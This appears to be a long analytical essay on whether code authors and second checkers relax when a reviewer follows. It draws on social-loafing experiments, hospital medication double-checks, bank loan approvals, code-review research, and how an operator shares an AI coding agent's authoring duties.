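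Torka and colleagues also found that people who worked harder in a team reported doing so, while people who worked less hard did not report it. Darley and Latané's students similarly denied that the other listeners had affected them. In Cymek's non-blinded experiment, however, second inspectors agreed less strongly than first inspectors that they had worked as hard as they would have alone (5.2 against 6.1 on a seven-point scale). The difference just missed significance (p = 0.051). Cymek takes this as a sign that second inspectors had consciously decided to ease off, or had come to think of the task as a quick check.

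Researchers disagree about how common loafing is outside the laboratory. Hüffmeier, Hertel and colleagues, in *In field settings group members (often) show effort gains*, argue that social psychologists came to regard loafing as almost inevitable partly because they relied on laboratory experiments. According to *Effort Gains in Occupational Teams*, people who feel indispensable to their team at work, and do not want to let it down, may try harder than they would alone. Cymek, however, expects loafing to be more common in the field, because people there feel less closely observed than participants in an experiment.

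Both could be right about different jobs. People have good reason to work harder when their colleagues depend on them and can see what they produce. But an approver who follows a capable author may not feel indispensable, so Cymek's worry seems more relevant to the person who checks second.

### Nurses, doctors and pharmacists

Children's hospitals have had nurses double-check medicines for decades. The nurses work with real patients, frequent interruptions and many other tasks, so their behaviour is a useful test of the laboratory results. Westbrook and colleagues (2020), in *Associations between double-checking and medication administration errors*, had observers watch 298 nurses give 5,140 doses on nine wards of a children's hospital. A reviewer who did not know which doses had been double-checked then looked for errors by comparing the observers' notes with the patients' records.

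The hospital required a double check for 3,563 of the doses. Nurses made a primed check in 92.5% of these cases, meaning that one nurse shared information that could influence the other, for example by reading out a dose and asking the other to agree with it. They made an independent check in only 36 cases, or 1%. In the remaining 6.5% they skipped the check or did not complete it. Compliance was very high, but nurses rarely made the kind of check assumed in the calculation for two independent inspectors.

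Westbrook and colleagues found no significant link between double-checking and errors for doses where the hospital required a double check. The odds of an error were 11% lower with a check, but the confidence interval ran from 35% lower to 21% higher. Nurses rarely skipped a required check, so there were few unchecked doses to compare with, and a modest benefit remains possible. The study included only 36 independent checks, too few to show whether independence helped. Each double check took 6.4 minutes on average, or 107 hours for every thousand doses.

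For the other 1,577 doses, nurses could choose whether to ask a colleague for a second check. They did so for 26% of the doses, and the odds of an error were 29% lower for those doses, a significant difference. A second check may work better when a nurse asks for it, perhaps because the nurse has a particular doubt to settle. But nurses who ask for optional checks may simply be more careful, which would produce the same figures even if the second nurse contributed nothing.

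*Understanding the informal aspects of medication processes to maintain patient safety*, an ethnographic study of children's units, shows how primed checks become normal. The units required two registered nurses to sign for each medicine, and nurses had come to use primed checking as a practical way to get the second signature. The researchers called it "performative at best". Nurses said they lacked the time and staff for independent checks, and some thought such checks unnecessary for familiar patients on familiar medicines. One nurse said of a dose unchanged for three shifts, "it was right on Wednesday, it's still right today". This is complacency about a colleague's work and one's own, and it persists because the assumption must be right nearly every time.

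People may also sign for a double check after doing little of it. In the hospital simulation *Opioid Room of Horrors*, participants completed a median of one of the seven steps in a double check. The most common step was checking the dose, which fewer than half of them did. *Procedural and documentation variations in intravenous infusion administration* (Furniss, Lyons and colleagues, 2018) found that double-checking policy and practice varied widely among 16 English hospital trusts, so results from one hospital may not hold in another.

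The second nurse may also look carefully and still not speak up. In interviews about double-checking medicines, Armitage (2008) found that people tend to defer to authority, feel less responsible, and neglect the check when short of time. Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2026) note in *Nurses' Adherence to Double-Checking* that a junior nurse may hesitate to question a dose that a senior colleague has prepared. They also cite a study in which nurses deliberately skipped checks when they thought the risk was low or trusted their own and their colleagues' accuracy. A nurse can check just as carefully and still defer, so measuring how long the second checker looks would not reveal deference. In software, it is most likely when a junior engineer has to approve a senior engineer's change.

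In *Oncology nurses' beliefs and attitudes towards the double-check of chemotherapy medications*, Schwappach, Taxis and Pfeiffer (2018) surveyed 274 nurses in three Swiss hospitals. Of these, 94% said they were convinced of the benefits of double-checking as practised there, but 28% called it an often superficial routine, and 45% said that two people sometimes make the same mistake during a check. While 15% admitted that they sometimes relied too much on the second person, 30% said that some of their colleagues did. This gap may arise because people notice reduced effort more readily in others than in themselves, or because several nurses had the same careless colleague in mind.

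The survey results are mixed on whether the nurse who goes first relaxes. Of the respondents, 95% found it reassuring that a co-worker would check the dangerous drugs they had prepared, and 49% said that a double check shares the responsibility. Either feeling could lead to less care. But 66% said they were particularly vigilant when a drug required a double check, because it must then be dangerous. Requiring approval for software changes might alert authors in the same way, but only if the rule is limited to risky changes.

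A doctor who writes a prescription is more like a software author than a nurse is, and the pharmacist who screens it is like an approver. Doctors could easily come to take less care over a dose because they expect the pharmacist to look it up. To show that this happens, researchers would need to compare similar prescriptions written with and without a pharmacist's check to follow. Counting the errors that pharmacists catch would not be enough, because a high count could result from careless doctors, difficult cases or good pharmacists. In Schwappach and colleagues' survey, 51% of nurses agreed that the main purpose of their double check was to catch prescribing errors. This is weak evidence that prescribers rely on nurses' checks, and even weaker evidence that they rely on pharmacists.

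### How an author differs from a first inspector

The second checker relaxes more reliably than the first, mainly when the second can see the first's result and the first seems competent. The experiments support this better than the hospital studies, which seldom measure each nurse's effort separately. But the experiments are few and mostly small, and several come from psychologists at the Technical University of Berlin, so replication elsewhere would be valuable. The finding about second checkers should apply reasonably well to approvers, because they also start from someone else's finished work. Concluding from the first checkers' behavior that authors will stay careful is much riskier.

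An author who relaxes may write more defects as well as catch fewer of them, but the experiments on inspection can measure only the second effect. Cymek's images would have contained 36 targets however little effort the first inspectors made. Suppose, as before, that one change in ten starts out with a defect and that author and approver each miss 30% of defects, which leaves a residual risk of 0.9%. If the author's miss rate rises to 50%, the risk rises to 1.5%. If the author also writes less carefully, so that 15% of changes start out with a defect, the risk rises to 2.25%.

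Authors also have more to gain from skipping checks than participants in the image search, who had no other work waiting. An author who skips a test can start on the next change. Authors must also look for mistakes in work that seemed right when they wrote it, which is harder than looking for a letter in somebody else's image.

On the other hand, Cymek's first inspectors tried slightly harder when someone else would see their marks, even though that person was a stranger, and authors have a reputation among colleagues to protect. But working with the same approvers for years can make authors less careful, because they learn which approvers catch mistakes and how much each one forgives.

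Like a software author, a nurse who prepares a dose can create an error as well as miss one. Schwappach and colleagues describe a study by O'Connell and colleagues of nurses who switched from double to single checking. The nurses had strongly opposed single checking beforehand, but a year and a half after the change they welcomed it and felt that it made them more accountable for the medicines they gave. If they were right about themselves, they had felt less accountable when a colleague was also checking. This doesn't show that they had prepared doses less carefully, but it is a reason to doubt that software authors will behave like Cymek's first inspectors.

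## Whether human authors take less care when a reviewer is waiting

Developers seem to take less care when a separate team will test their work, and more when a colleague will read it. The evidence for either effect is weak, since most of it comes from managers describing their own reorganisations and developers describing their own behaviour. Banks have better records of how people prepare work for an approver. When someone else must approve a loan, loan officers seem to put in as much effort as when they decide alone, but they present their clients more favourably.

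### Companies that removed their testers

Yahoo's engineers used to hand finished code to a quality assurance team for testing before release. Perry (2015), in *Yahoo's Engineers Move to Coding Without a Net*, reported that the company had ended this practice, mostly between mid-2014 and early 2015. Code then went live as the engineer left it, and a bad mistake could shut down systems that customers were using. Yahoo's chief architect, Amotz Maimon, and a senior vice president, Jay Rossiter, said the change led to fewer errors and much faster development.

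Maimon later reported in *Coding Without a Net at Yahoo, Part Two* (2016) that Yahoo was sending out four to five times as many updates, and that the "relative number" of failures caused by changes had fallen by about 80%, but declined to release the underlying numbers. If "relative number" means failures per update, engineers need not have become more careful. Suppose they make mistakes at the same rate but release the same work in five small updates instead of one large one. Each update then contains a fifth of the mistakes, a fall of 80%. Maimon did say that updates had become smaller and simpler. The total number of these failures also fell, but with four to five times as many updates, it can have fallen by at most about 20%.

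Perry's *No More QA*, a summary on the discussion site Slashdot, drew the objection that a company that dismisses its testers will find fewer bugs. CIOReview reports the same objection from companies that kept their testers. The objection is weaker against Maimon's figures, which count failures in live systems. People notice a crash whether or not the company employs testers, though they may not notice a wrong total.

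A more serious difficulty is that Yahoo changed several other things at once. It replaced slow manual tests with automated ones, moved some testers into development, and released each change when it was ready instead of in large batches. Any of these could have reduced failures even if engineers took no more care than before. The executives themselves told Perry that human checkers had been adding errors, which is a different explanation from engineers being lazy.

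iTnews' *The Iconic ditches QA from software dev* reports that The Iconic, an online fashion retailer, moved its testers into engineering jobs. Oliver Brennan, the head of development, justified the move by saying that developers were already testing their own work and that a second layer "just makes people lazy". He gave no error counts. The company also put every new feature behind a toggle, a switch that turns the feature off without a new release, and made developers responsible for monitoring what they had written.

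Toggles make mistakes easier to undo, so risk compensation would give developers a reason to take less care. Brennan seemed content with that. When one team's change to image processing broke the site for almost an hour, Brennan argued that the recovery was what mattered. The Iconic's experience doesn't show that developers became more careful once the testers had gone, though the company may have been right to accept more breakage in return for speed.

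Microsoft's history comes closer to showing authors who leave work for the next person. Until 2014 it employed specialists to write tests, typically one for every two developers. In *How Microsoft does Quality Assurance (QA)*, Gergely recalls being a developer on Skype for the Xbox One. Some of his colleagues wanted the specialists to write even the unit tests, which check small pieces of code in isolation. Others thought developers should write these because they are so closely tied to the code, and that side won. Gergely believes nobody would have raised the question on a team without testers. That is plausible, but several of the developers had come from the games industry, where programmers seldom write automated tests.

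After Microsoft merged the two jobs, Brian Harry, who worked on its Visual Studio Team Services, listed developers' lack of accountability among the faults of the old arrangement. He reported that quality was improving, but the team had also changed its tests. Before the merger it relied on large tests of the whole product and had few unit tests, and afterward this reversed. The team threw away tens of thousands of old tests, which took most of a day to run, and wrote new ones. Developers who learn about their mistakes within minutes can fix more of them without being any more conscientious.

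Individual accounts point both ways. Nordmann, a consultant, writes in *Don't Do Quality Assurance* that clients' developers relaxed as soon as finding problems was somebody else's job, and that teams with testers often shipped more bugs. But teams with buggy products also have more reason to hire testers. One of the Slashdot readers reported hunting harder for bugs because the testers would hunt harder still.

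These accounts make it plausible that testers let developers relax, but they can't be used to estimate by how much. They also concern testers, who run finished software, while an approver reads the change and must agree to it. A developer may find it more reasonable to leave testing to a full-time tester than to a colleague who reads the change between other tasks.

### Loan officers whose ratings need approval

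Brown, Schaller and colleagues (2015), in *Internal Control and Strategic Communication within Firms*, studied 10,568 credit ratings that 580 loan officers at six Swiss banks gave to small businesses. The loan officer answered seven questions about the client's management and prospects, and a statistical model combined the answers with the client's accounts to produce a rating from 1 to 8. The officer could override this rating but had to give reasons. A credit officer then had to approve 77% of the ratings and could change them. Loan officers knew in advance which ratings needed approval, because this depended on their own rank and on how much the bank stood to lose if the client failed to pay.

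Brown and colleagues used a rough measure of effort: how often loan officers answered "average" or left the model's rating unchanged, as someone making little effort might. Loan officers did so about equally often whether or not the rating needed approval. But when approval was needed, they proposed higher ratings, equivalent to one extra notch in every five cases.

Credit officers reversed only about one in eight of the inflated ratings. They were more likely to reverse an override than to question a generous answer to one of the seven questions. Loan officers who had used the system more did more of their inflating through the answers. After a correction, loan officers inflated the next rating just as much. Credit officers didn't single out the people who inflated most often.

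At the two banks with data on defaults, these loan officers' judgement predicted which clients would default about as well when someone had to approve it as when nobody did, so the officers weren't being careless. They pushed ratings up because their pay and prospects depended partly on how much they lent. An author who wants a change approved quickly has a similar motive to describe it as simpler or better tested than it is. Authors who work with the same approver for long enough may also learn what that person checks, and be most careful there.

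The banks did not choose at random which ratings needed approval. Most required it for nearly every rating or for almost none, so the comparison is largely between banks. At the only bank with a good mixture of ratings that did and didn't need approval, the effect was about half as large and not statistically significant once Brown and colleagues controlled for the loan officers' experience.

*Playing the devil's advocate* (Berg, 2014) has stronger evidence, but only on the combined result of both people's work, here a loan officer's and a risk manager's. Loan officers at a large European bank could grant a mortgage alone unless the applicant's credit rating and the size of the loan relative to the property's value crossed a fixed threshold, in which case a risk manager also had to agree. Berg compared loans on either side of the threshold among some 76,000 applications, and also studied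 what changed when the bank moved the threshold in May 2009. Requiring the risk manager's approval cut defaults by more than half. For example, in one group of applicants before the move, 5.3% of loans below the threshold defaulted, compared with 1.8% of the apparently riskier loans above it.

These loan officers had good reason to rely on the risk manager. The bank rewarded them for how much they lent, and people there blamed high default rates on risk management. If the loan officers did relax, the risk manager more than made up for it. In one of Berg's examples, the risk manager turned down the buyers of an old house because nobody had budgeted for the repairs it clearly needed. But the bank paid its risk managers a fixed salary to contain losses, so they had no stake in getting the loan through, whereas a software approver on the author's own team often wants the change released as much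 as the author does.

### Developers who expect a colleague to read their code

Alami and Ernst (2024), in *Understanding the Building Blocks of Accountability in Software Engineering*, interviewed 12 software engineers about why they feel answerable for their work. Some of the pressure came from the organisation, through bonuses or the threat of a missed promotion. The rest came from colleagues, because engineers wanted to return their peers' good treatment and keep a good reputation in the team. Testing and code review reinforced both kinds.

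In *Accountability in Code Review* (Alami, Jensen and Ernst, 2025), 16 engineers described what makes them care about the quality of their code. Their reasons were personal standards, professional integrity, pride in the code and reputation. Only reputation clearly depends on somebody else looking. An engineer with high personal standards would presumably write careful code even if nobody reviewed it. The interviews are therefore better evidence that many authors stay careful when a reviewer is waiting than that a reviewer makes them more careful.

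People seldom tell an interviewer that they are careless, and Torka and colleagues found that people who work less hard in a team do not report it. Alami and colleagues recognised this problem and also held four focus groups, each with five or six engineers in a simulated code review. Once the review began, responsibility for quality passed from the individual author to the group. Alami and colleagues consider this a strength of code review. It might also let an author relax, since about half of the Swiss nurses surveyed by Schwappach and colleagues said that a double check shares the responsibility.

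In the second hour of each session, a large language model took over as the reviewer, and the sense of mutual obligation broke down. Engineers did not feel they could be accountable to a machine. This suggests that authors take more care only for a reviewer whose opinion matters to them. However, the model always came second, which may have affected the result. The engineers also doubted its reliability, so they may have reacted to poor-quality reviews more than to the absence of a person.

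The largest set of records comes from Cisco. AgileConnection's *The Largest Case Study of Code Reviews—Ever* describes a study by Jason Cohen, the founder of SmartBear, which made the review tool Cisco was using. Cohen told Dr. Dobb's that 50 developers carried out 2,500 reviews over ten months. In about 15% of the reviews, the author had annotated the change beforehand. Authors use such annotations to tell reviewers which files to read first and to defend how they made each edit.

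Reviewers found hardly any defects in the annotated changes. Conley reports that the most common defect density was zero and that it never exceeded 30 per thousand lines of code. *Research Proposal #1*, also by Conley, describes Cohen's theory that authors who have to justify each edit think it through again and find their own mistakes. An expected reader could plausibly make an author more careful in this way, because people rarely write explanations that nobody will read.

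But Cohen observed which changes authors chose to annotate, rather than assigning some authors to annotate theirs. Careful developers may annotate more often, or authors may prefer to annotate changes that are easy to explain. Cohen also counted only the defects that reviewers found, and they may have missed some. A confident explanation could lead a reviewer to overlook a mistake, just as a nurse who reads out a dose can influence the colleague who checks it. Researchers could distinguish these possibilities by counting how many production failures annotated and unannotated changes later caused.

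Cohen could not compare these authors with authors who expected no review, because Cisco's developers reviewed every change in the study. Still, in 85% of reviews, authors did not make the extra effort to annotate their changes, even though they knew a colleague would read them.

### What it costs an author when a reviewer finds a mistake

An author may relax in front of one reviewer and take more trouble for another because their comments matter to a different degree. Let B again be the author's loss from a defect in production, E the loss if the reviewer finds it first, and r the chance that the reviewer does so. Without a reviewer, each defect that the author misses costs the author B. With a reviewer, the expected cost is

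r × E + (1 − r) × B

This is higher than B only if E is higher than B. However good the reviewer is, review gives the author more reason to be careful only if it is worse for the author to have a colleague find a mistake than to have it cause a failure in production.

Suppose an author who is on call would lose 100 from a failure but only 20 from a colleague's critical comment. A reviewer who finds 70% of defects cuts the author's expected loss from each defect from 100 to 44, so the author has less than half as much reason to take care. If another team deals with failures and the author loses only 10 from each, the same reviewer raises the expected loss from 10 to 17, which gives the author more reason to take care.

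This fits much of the evidence. Yahoo's engineers probably suffered little when a tester sent back a bug, and more when their mistake took down a live system. The engineers whom Alami and colleagues interviewed cared a lot about what their peers thought. The first inspectors in the laboratory, who worked slightly harder when a partner would see their marks, had no production failures to worry about. The loan officers kept inflating ratings after being corrected, which suggests that the correction did them very little harm.

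E depends partly on whether the reviewer can tell who was careless. A missing test is easy to spot and reflects badly on the author. A wrong belief about how a bank treats repeated payments may look like an honest mistake, even if the author could have checked it in ten minutes. Authors who care about their reputation therefore have more reason to tidy what a reviewer will see than to investigate what only the author could know. The experienced loan officers did something similar when they inflated the answers that credit officers rarely corrected. An operator who submits an agent's work unread may risk even less damage to their reputation if colleagues blame the agent.

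Organisations often try to keep E low. Embedded Artistry's *Best Practices for Peer Code Review* says managers should never use defects found in review to evaluate performance. It also recommends reviewing at least some code when there is no time to review everything, because of an "ego effect", another name for the accountability effect. A team can follow both pieces of advice if pride keeps authors careful without formal penalties. If it doesn't, removing every penalty for mistakes found in review may leave authors with no reason to avoid them.

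The formula leaves out two things that have opposite effects. Shared blame may lower B once an approver has agreed to the change. A reviewer's comment usually arrives within a day or so, while a failure may take months to appear or never happen, so authors who care more about what happens soon will give the reviewer's opinion more weight than the formula does.

### An experiment that would settle it

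None of these researchers ran an experiment that told some working programmers to expect a reviewer and others to expect none, then compared what they submitted. A company could do this with its less risky changes. Before the author starts work, the company would randomly decide whether the change will go to a reviewer or go live as soon as it passes the automated tests, and tell the author. An author who found out only after finishing the change could still adjust how carefully they checked it, but not how carefully they wrote it.

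The main result would be the number of defects in each change when the author first submits it. To protect users, engineers who do not know the outcome of the draw would inspect every change for defects before release, and researchers would later add any that turn up in production. Authors could learn of this inspection only afterwards, since otherwise they would all expect a check. Researchers would also record the time authors spend and the tests they write, to see how they adjust. The company could also put half of the authors on call for failures, to see whether that changes their response to a reviewer.

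The experiment would have to be large. With the defect and miss rates used earlier, careful authors submit a defective change 3% of the time, and authors who relax enough to miss half of their defects submit one 5% of the time. The company would need about 1,500 changes in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting that difference. The total of 3,000 is slightly more than Cisco's 50 developers reviewed in ten months. Testing whether being on call alters the effect would take several times as many changes.

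Authors who test thoroughly out of habit, because most of their changes go to a reviewer, will probably test the few exceptions just as thoroughly. If the company chooses at random which changes skip review, it might therefore find no difference, even if the same people would become careless after a year without reviewers, or more careful after a year of dealing with their own failures. The company would also need to exempt some randomly chosen teams from review for long enough for their habits to change.

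## What reviewers assume the author has already tested

Reviewers seldom run the change they are reading. They rely on the author, and on tests the author usually wrote, for evidence that it works. This is often a sensible use of their time, but it fails when the author tested less than the reviewer assumes. Nobody has a good estimate of how many defects review prevents.

### What a reviewer takes on trust at each step

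In *When Testing Meets Code Review*, Spadini, Aniche and colleagues (2018) interviewed 12 developers. All of them read the description of a change before its code. One imagines how they would have made the change and which files it should touch. Four reject a change at once if the files look very different from what they expected. This check catches a change that doesn't match its description, but not a description that is wrong about the problem.

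The reviewer then looks at the automated test results. At Google, tools run these tests when the author sends the change, and can return it before a reviewer sees it. A pass shows that the code did what the tests required, but the reviewer has to trust that the tests would have failed if the code were wrong. A developer interviewed by Spadini and colleagues complained that authors "tend to test what they implemented and not what they should have implemented". In the payment example, if the author tests the retry change against a simulated bank that discards duplicate requests, the test will pass even if the real bank doesn't discard them.

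Review tools show the edited lines but little of the surrounding code, so the reviewer relies on the author's understanding of the code that didn't change. Reviewers also pay less attention to later files. Bacchelli (2022) reports that in more than half of reviews, the reviewer started with whichever file the tool showed first. Shape of Code's *Impact of number of files on number of review comments* (2022) reanalysed 219,476 pull requests from 138 Java projects and found about 16% fewer comments on each successive file. At that rate, the fifth file gets about half as many comments as the first.

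Google tells reviewers to ask why the author chose an approach before assuming it is wrong, and to accept the author's preference if several approaches are equally good. This keeps reviews civil and quick. But the answers come from the author, so if a reviewer asks whether it is safe to repeat a payment request, an author who is mistaken about how the bank handles repeats may confidently say yes.

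Many Google reviewers approve a change in the same message that requests edits to it, expecting the author to make the edits without another round of review. The final version can then go live without anyone but the author having read it.

### What an approval certifies

A Google reviewer can certify that a change does what its author claims without running it. Google expects reviewers to check that a change has proper tests, but the author writes those tests and tools run most of them. Google describes the process as "optimized around the trust we place in our engineers". In code review, it puts more weight on whether people will still understand the code years later than on correctness.

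*Modern Code Review*, an online overview of the research, reports that the median change at Google is 24 lines long and gets final approval in under four hours, and that more than three quarters of changes have only one reviewer.

When a change needs two approvals, the second approver may rely on the first. Google says that a code owner who approves after a colleague can quickly check that the colleague "did due diligence", then concentrate on whether the change suits that part of the system. The owner then relies on the colleague, who relied on the author, even though the owner may know best what could go wrong.

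A programmer's essay, *The burden of proof for code reviews*, explicitly defends this trust. It argues that if a change comes with good tests that pass, reviewers should presume it correct, and anyone who disagrees should have to show what is wrong. The essay also complains that reviewers ask questions they could answer by running the code. This complaint matters because presuming a change correct is safe only if somebody seriously tries to prove it wrong.

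### What reviewers run and read

None of these studies counted how often reviewers run the code. Two of the 12 developers whom Spadini and colleagues interviewed said they download a change and open it in their own programming tools, and one usually does so to watch the feature and its tests run. This is practical only when the system is small enough to set up quickly.

A reviewer who doesn't run the code can't assume that the author has tested everything. *Effective Technical Reviews* (2024) advises authors to run the easy tests before a review, but notes that they often leave difficult ones, such as tests of error recovery, until afterwards, because edits prompted by the review could force them to repeat those tests. This is reasonable if both the author and the reviewer know about it. Otherwise the reviewer may believe that the author has already tested error recovery, and after approval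 nothing may remind the author to do it.

Tests get less scrutiny than the code they are supposed to check. Spadini and colleagues analysed more than 300,000 reviews from the open-source projects Eclipse, OpenStack and Qt, excluding reviews without comments. When a change contained both tests and production code, which is the code that users run, reviewers commented on 43% of the production files but only 29% of the test files. When a change contained only tests, they commented on 48% of the files, compared with 44% when it contained only production code. Reviewers are evidently willing to discuss tests, but neglect them when there is also production code to read.

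Spadini and colleagues also found that test files were no less likely than production files to contain defects. Yet five of the 12 developers said they sometimes don't look at the tests, because it is enough to see that tests exist. One explained that "you trust the developer who wrote it (maybe we trust too much sometimes)". Another pointed out that a manager will call about a bug in production, but not about a bug in a test.

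Comments are an imperfect measure of reading, since a reviewer may study a test and have nothing to say. One developer also said GitHub lists the tests after the rest of the code, so reviewers may neglect them partly because they come last.

A recent replication, *Test Code Review in the Era of GitHub Actions* (Sun, Wu and colleagues, 2026), found a smaller gap in 68,892 pull requests from six large GitHub projects. When a change contained both production and test files, reviewers commented on 36% of the production files and 27% of the test files, and the first comment was on a production file 74% of the time. When the two kinds of file came in separate changes, reviewers commented on 39% of production files and 38% of test files.

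### What reviewers comment on

Developers most often say they review code to find defects, but most of their comments concern something else, such as readability or style. Bacchelli and Bird (2013), in *Expectations, Outcomes, and Challenges Of Modern Code Review*, classified hundreds of comments at Microsoft and found that reviews were less about defects than people expected. Czerwonka, Greiler and Tilford (2015), in *Code Reviews Do Not Find Bugs*, found that about 15% of comments at Microsoft pointed to a possible defect, and fewer still to one serious enough to block the change. *Modern Code Review* reports a range of 14% to 25% across several studies. For test files, Spadini and colleagues found that 9% of 600 comments concerned possible defects, and Sun and colleagues found 5.5% of 770. *A Roadmap on Modern Code Review* (2024) reports that only about 1% of review comments address security.

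These percentages do not justify the title that Czerwonka and colleagues chose. Entropic Thoughts' *Code Reviews Do Find Bugs* objects that the share of comments that concern defects is not the share of defects that reviewers find. A reviewer who spots the only defect in a change and also suggests nine clearer names has found every defect, even though only 10% of the comments concern one. The figures do show that a long discussion is poor evidence that anybody checked whether the code works.

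Automated tests seem to shorten the discussion of pull requests. *The silent helper* (Cassee, Vasilescu and Serebrenik, 2020) studied 685 GitHub projects that had adopted Travis CI, a service that builds and tests each change automatically. People discussed pull requests less after the switch, but authors did not revise them correspondingly less. The tests may have reported problems that reviewers used to point out, in which case the reduced discussion did no harm.

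More worryingly, people may stop examining tests once a machine runs them. Sun and colleagues looked for this in projects that adopted GitHub Actions, a similar service. In two of them, Pandas and Spark, the typical share of test files that received a comment fell abruptly after adoption, and in Spark it kept falling. In three others the share was close to zero before and after, so it had little room to fall.

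Across all six projects, however, reviewers' attention did not shift significantly from tests to production code (p = 0.54). The shift was significant (p = 0.007) only when Sun and colleagues left out VSCode, where reviewers hardly ever comment on tests. That was a reason to exclude it, but a result that depends on dropping one of six projects is fragile. The mix of topics in the comments did not change significantly either.

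There is also some evidence that automated tests attract reviewers. *Impact of Continuous Integration on Code Reviews* used 578,000 automated build records and found that a successful build makes new people more likely to join a review. Both findings could be true if a pass persuades people that a change is worth reading but leaves them with less to say about it.

### Why trusting the author is often sensible

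Reviewers can't read everything closely, and an author's record helps them decide where to look. Suppose a reviewer has two changes to approve, each from a different author, and time to read only one carefully. One author's changes contain a defect 2% of the time and the other's 10%. Careful reading catches 70% of defects, while skimming catches 30%. A hundred such pairs contain 12 defects on average. The reviewer catches 7.6 of them by always reading the weaker author's change carefully and 4.4 by always choosing the stronger author's, so treating both authors with equal suspicion would waste attention.

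Reviewers can hardly avoid using what they know about an author. *Modern Code Review* describes an experiment at Google in which a browser extension hid authors' names in more than 5,000 reviews. Excluding reviews for language style, reviewers still correctly guessed the author 77% of the time, from clues such as programming style and earlier conversations.

But a record of few failures in production is partly the reviewers' work. If an author submits ten defective changes in a hundred and reviewers catch seven, users see only three. An approver who credits that low number to the author's care and starts to skim removes some of the checking that kept it low. Second checkers in the laboratory relaxed similarly when they could see a reliable partner's results. A record is also useful only if the author's future work resembles the past, which is harder to assume of an agent whose underlying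 model may change.

### A migration that passed its tests

A migration script changes the structure or contents of an existing database. Suppose a payment service has occasionally charged customers twice for one order. An engineer writes a script that keeps the earliest payment for each order, deletes any others, and adds a rule that allows only one payment per order. The engineer runs it on a laptop, where the database has the right tables but no payments. It finishes in under a second without errors, and the engineer writes in the description of the change that the script works and all tests pass.

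The approver sees the passing test run. The test system creates a fresh database each time, applies the script while the database is empty, and then records one payment for each of a few invented orders. The run therefore shows that the database can execute the script and that the new rule accepts ordinary payments, but the script never deleted anything because there was nothing to delete. The approver knows the author as a careful engineer, reads a dozen lines that match the description, and approves the change.

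In production, some customers pay in two instalments, so their orders correctly have two payment records. The script deletes the second one, and these customers soon receive reminders for money they have already paid. Reverting the code doesn't restore the deleted records.

The author tested the script, and the automated tests passed. Both used an empty database, so the automated tests could not catch what the author's own test had missed, even though the two results looked like separate evidence to the approver. The author's good record was also misleading, because most of it came from ordinary features, which can often be tested well starting from an empty database. If the approver had asked how many payments the script deleted when the author ran it, the answer, none, would have exposed the problem.

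An approver who knew about instalments might also have caught the problem by reading the change more closely. But the passing test run made a closer reading seem less necessary, and nothing in the edited lines referred to how customers pay.

### Whether review reduces defects

The best-known evidence that review prevents defects comes from McIntosh and colleagues, who studied the open-source projects Qt, VTK and ITK. They measured review coverage, the share of changes that were reviewed, and participation, which includes how much reviewers discussed the changes. According to Spadini and colleagues' summary, poor coverage was associated with up to two additional defects per component after release, and poor participation with up to five.

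The findings about participation have not held up well. In *Do Code Review Measures Explain the Incidence of Post-Release Defects?*, Krutauz, Dey and colleagues (2020) reanalysed the Qt data and applied the same method to Google Chrome. They compared statistical models with and without review measures, such as discussion length and the number of hurried reviews. Adding the review measures raised the share of variation in defects between components that the model explained from 61% to 62% for one Qt release, and from 64% to 66% for the next. Discussion length was among the more influential review measures in Qt, but made no significant difference in Chrome.

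Krutauz and colleagues discussed their results with McIntosh, who did not expect review measures to outweigh traditional predictors such as a component's size and earlier defects. A further analysis showed no direct link between the review measures and later defects. Changes without discussion tended to be in files with many earlier defects, and those files went on to have more.

These results don't show that review is ineffective. Chrome requires a review for every change. If those reviews caught half of the defects in every component, they would do a lot of good, but the benefit would not appear in these models, which only measure why some components have more defects than others. Teams may also review their most troublesome code most carefully, which would hide some of the benefit. Krutauz and colleagues did not measure review coverage, so their replication neither supports nor contradicts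 McIntosh's result about it. Their closest measure, the number of changes that only the author had approved, had little effect in Qt.

Full review coverage doesn't eliminate defects. In *Revisiting Code Ownership and its Relationship with Software Quality*, Thongtanunam, McIntosh and colleagues (2016) studied modules from six releases of Qt and OpenStack in which every change had been reviewed. Depending on the release, 18% to 40% of these modules still had defects after release. Defects were more likely where more of the people involved had done little writing or reviewing in that module, perhaps because such people have to take more on trust. But it may also be that difficult modules, which would have had more defects anyway, need help from more outsiders.

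Researchers could plant known defects in realistic changes, randomly vary what the descriptions say about the author's testing, and count how many defects reviewers find. This would measure how many fewer they find when they believe the author has already tested the change. Project records cannot be used to measure this because they contain only the defects that somebody eventually found.

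## Who does the author's work when an agent writes the change

An agent can write a change, test it and describe it, but it may not know why the company wants the change, and it loses nothing if the change fails. Knowing the reason and bearing the consequences therefore fall to the operator, who sets the agent to work and often submits the result under their own name. An operator who reads the result before submitting it adds a third check to those of the agent and the approver. If the operator forwards it unread, the approver is the first person to look at it.

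### The author's five duties

Suppose an operator asks an agent to raise the payment service's number of retries from one to three. The author's duties then divide as follows.

| Duty | What the agent can do | What remains for the operator | If the operator forwards the work unread |
|---|---|---|---|
| Understand the change | Read the code and work out what depends on the edit | Compare the edit with its purpose and with facts that the code doesn't contain | Nobody does this before the approver |
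| Test it | Run the existing tests and write new ones | Judge whether the tests would catch a mistake | Nobody does this before the approver |
| Describe it truthfully | Write the description | Compare the description with the edit and the test results | Nobody vouches for the description |
| Answer questions | Draft answers | Explain the intention and the choices | The operator passes questions to the agent |
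| Bear the cost of failure | Nothing | Lose time and reputation | The operator may blame the agent, and whoever is on call does the repairs |

The agent may do its part better than a hurried engineer, for instance by reading every file that uses the number of retries. But if nobody has written down how the bank treats repeated requests, the agent may base the code, the test and the description on the same wrong assumption about duplicates. An operator who has worked with the bank could spot the mistake quickly.

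Camargo (2026), in *It Is Not My Code Anymore*, distinguishes who produced a piece of code from who must answer for it. In Camargo's example, a model writes an expression that divides by zero, a developer approves it without paying close attention, and a student can't enrol. Knowing that the model produced the mistake doesn't settle who should have caught it or who must now get the student enrolled. Camargo also summarises a study by Seo and colleagues, whose 30 participants felt less ownership of code as AI contributed more to it, but remained about as willing to be accountable for systems in production. That is encouraging, but someone willing to answer for a failure may still not have read the code beforehand.

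### What the operator gains by reading

The operator can rely on both the agent's tests and the approver to catch defects. Suppose 10 changes in 100 start with a defect, and the agent's tests, the operator's reading and the approver's reading each miss 30% of the defects that reach them. If the operator were the only check, reading all 100 changes would stop seven defects. But the agent's tests leave only three defects, and the operator stops about two of them. The approver would have caught most of those anyway, so the operator's reading keeps only 0.63 defects out of production. At 20 minutes per change, that is about 53 hours of reading for each defect prevented, compared with about 5 hours if the operator were the only check.

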